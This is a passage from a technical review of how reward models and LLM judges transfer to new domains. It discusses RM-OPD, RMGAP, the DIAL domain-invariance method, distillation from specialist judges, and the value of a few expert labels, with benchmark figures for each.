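Training a judge in one field sometimes improves it in another. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a generative judge on pairs of answers to mathematics problems. The judge's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 86.6% to 96.4% in mathematics and from 86.8% to 91.6% in code, which it had not yet been trained on, but fell from 71.9% to 68.9% on safety. Checking a proof and checking a program both require step-by-step logic, while deciding whether a request is dangerous depends more on the user's likely intent.

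#### Different standards

Finally, transfer can fail because people in the new domain may want different qualities in a text. A reward model that applies the standard it learned elsewhere can then score the wrong text higher, even if it represents the content of both accurately.

The writing tests offer weak evidence of this. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 38% of the LAMP pairs and with the public on 55% of the LM Arena pairs. For OpenAI's o3, a newer model, the figures were 41.4% and 59.6%. Professional writers and the public may like different prose, and the models' choices were closer to the public's. The public votes are also noisy, which could explain why no judge did well on them.

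*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) isolates the effect of changing the preference by keeping the topic fixed. Each of its 1,097 sets contains four replies to the same basic question, which differ in style, such as how formal, detailed or technical they are. Language models then wrote four versions of the question, each describing a situation in which a different reply fits best. In one set about the meaning of "armed robbery", a short, formal reply fits a request for a precise legal definition, while a longer, casual one fits a request from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers.

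Each of the four replies is the right answer to exactly one version of the question. A reward model that ranked them in the same order regardless of the situation would therefore pick the right one 25% of the time, however accurately it scored general quality. In pairwise comparisons, it would be right 50% of the time, because every pair appears once with each reply as the winner.

Of 24 models, Qwen3-235B, a large language model that ranked all four replies at once, picked the right reply most often, 49.3% of the time. The smaller Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B almost matched it at choosing among four and had the best result on pairs, 70.0%. The stated preference evidently had some effect on these models' choices, but they still missed the right reply among four about half the time on everyday subjects.

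Qwen3-235B's judgements were also unstable. When Zhou and Li rephrased a request in two ways without changing its meaning, the model ranked the replies in the same order in only 16% of cases, compared with 58% for the Skywork model.

Language models wrote all the questions and replies in RMGAP, so the results may differ for requests from real users. Judging these replies is easier in one respect than most expert judgement, because each request describes what the user needs. A microbiologist comparing two proposals rarely writes down how much weight to give originality relative to feasibility, so a reward model moved to microbiology would have to infer that standard from examples or apply the one it already had.

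The right remedy depends on whether the topic or the preference has changed. If only the topic has changed, the old verdicts still apply, and the model needs to recognise the same qualities in unfamiliar material. If the preference has changed, some of the old verdicts are now wrong, and more text alone won't show which ones.

### What improves transfer?

#### Making two domains look alike

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, tried to transfer judgements to a domain with plenty of texts but no labels. Their method, DIAL, gives the reward model a second output, called a critic, and repeats three steps:

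1. The critic learns to give high scores to texts from the labelled domain and low scores to texts from the unlabelled one.
2. The network changes its internal numbers to bring the critic's average scores for the two domains together.
3. The ordinary scoring head learns from the labelled preference pairs.

If this works, the network represents a good answer in the new domain in much the same way as a good answer in the old one, so the scoring head can recognise both. Wu and Choudhury tested the method on four kinds of change:

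| Labelled domain and new domain | Without DIAL | With DIAL | Trained on labels from the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English forum answers to Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Tidied forum answers to the original posts | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Parts of student essays to whole essays (correlation with human scores) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

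DIAL worked as well as new labels when only the language changed. It closed about half of the gap on the tidied posts and the safety examples, but less than a fifth on whole essays. Two simpler methods reached a correlation of 0.57 on the essays, so the critic added almost nothing there.

The order makes sense. Translating an answer or correcting its spelling leaves its merits mostly intact, but judging a whole essay is a different task from judging one of its parts, since an essay can contain strong paragraphs and still have a weak overall argument.

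Wu and Choudhury also prove that the error in the new domain is at most the error in the old domain plus a term that grows with the distance between the two domains' texts. The proof assumes that the same true scoring rule applies in both domains, so DIAL can address a change of topic but not experts who judge by a new standard.

Making the domains look alike can also hide a shortcut. In Wu and Choudhury's example, a model learns to pick the odd one out from several fruits and one vegetable, then has to pick the one fruit from several vegetables. The model could match up the two kinds of food and still learn only to avoid fruit. They suggest using more varied unlabelled examples to make such mistakes less likely.

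#### Combining specialists

If a model needs to judge several known fields, training it for one can make it worse at another. When Su and colleagues trained their judge on mathematics, code and safety together, its safety accuracy rose to 82.2%, but its accuracy in mathematics fell from 96.4% to 92.6%.

An alternative, RM-OPD, trains a separate specialist model for each field, then uses the specialists to train a single new model, the student. The student writes out a judgement, and the specialist for that field calculates how likely it would have been to write each word itself. Training then makes the student more likely to write the words to which the specialist gave a high probability. This gives the student feedback on every step of its reasoning, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives feedback only on whether the final verdict was right.

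On RewardBench, the student averaged 91.6% across the three fields, compared with 91.7% for the specialists and 89.5% for the judge trained on all the data at once. Judgements about mathematics were longer and made up 63% of the words, so Su and colleagues also had to stop mathematics from dominating. Without this correction, the student's accuracy across a wider set of tests fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety.

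The evidence for fields outside the training data is mixed. On ordinary chat, the student scored 61.0%, slightly higher than the original language model (59.4%) and the judge trained on everything at once (58.1%). On creative writing, the student beat that judge by 5.3 points when choosing the best of several pieces, but scored lower when comparing pairs (65.0% against 67.7%).

RM-OPD also used 74,000 labelled pairs from the three fields it was built to judge. It could help a hospital that already has separate reward models for accuracy and safety, but a small field would still need to collect its own labels.

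#### A few labels from the new domain

The most direct remedy is to collect ratings from experts in the new domain. When Zouhar and colleagues added 1,000 medical ratings to COMET's training data, its rank correlation with human ratings of medical translations rose from 0.287 to 0.313. With 6,000 ratings it reached 0.328, so the first 1,000 produced more than 60% of the gain.

Unlike DIAL and ANCHOR, new labels can correct both unfamiliarity with a topic and a wrong standard. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, proposed training a reward model on general preferences first and then on a small set from the target domain. They give the example of a question about the most valuable films. Someone at a film seminar might want an analysis of the acting and camerawork, while someone at a business meeting might want the box-office figures. A model can learn from general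 preferences to favour clear and relevant answers, but it needs examples from the seminar or the meeting to learn which kind of value matters.

Results are less dependable with very few labels. In Wu and Choudhury's test with ten safety examples, DIAL's accuracy was 85%, 97% or 94%, depending on which ten they used. That dataset is also unusually easy, since a model trained on all its labels made no errors. On the writing tests, adding five examples to GPT-4o's prompt raised its average from 40.9% to 54.3%, and Chakrabarty and colleagues found no further improvement from adding more.

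A developer with a small budget should therefore keep some of the new labels for testing. With 300 independent pairs, the margin of error is about six points, small enough to detect a loss as large as the one between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful. The test should include pairs in which the better output is shorter, plainer or from a less polished writer, because a model that relies on shortcuts will do worst on those.
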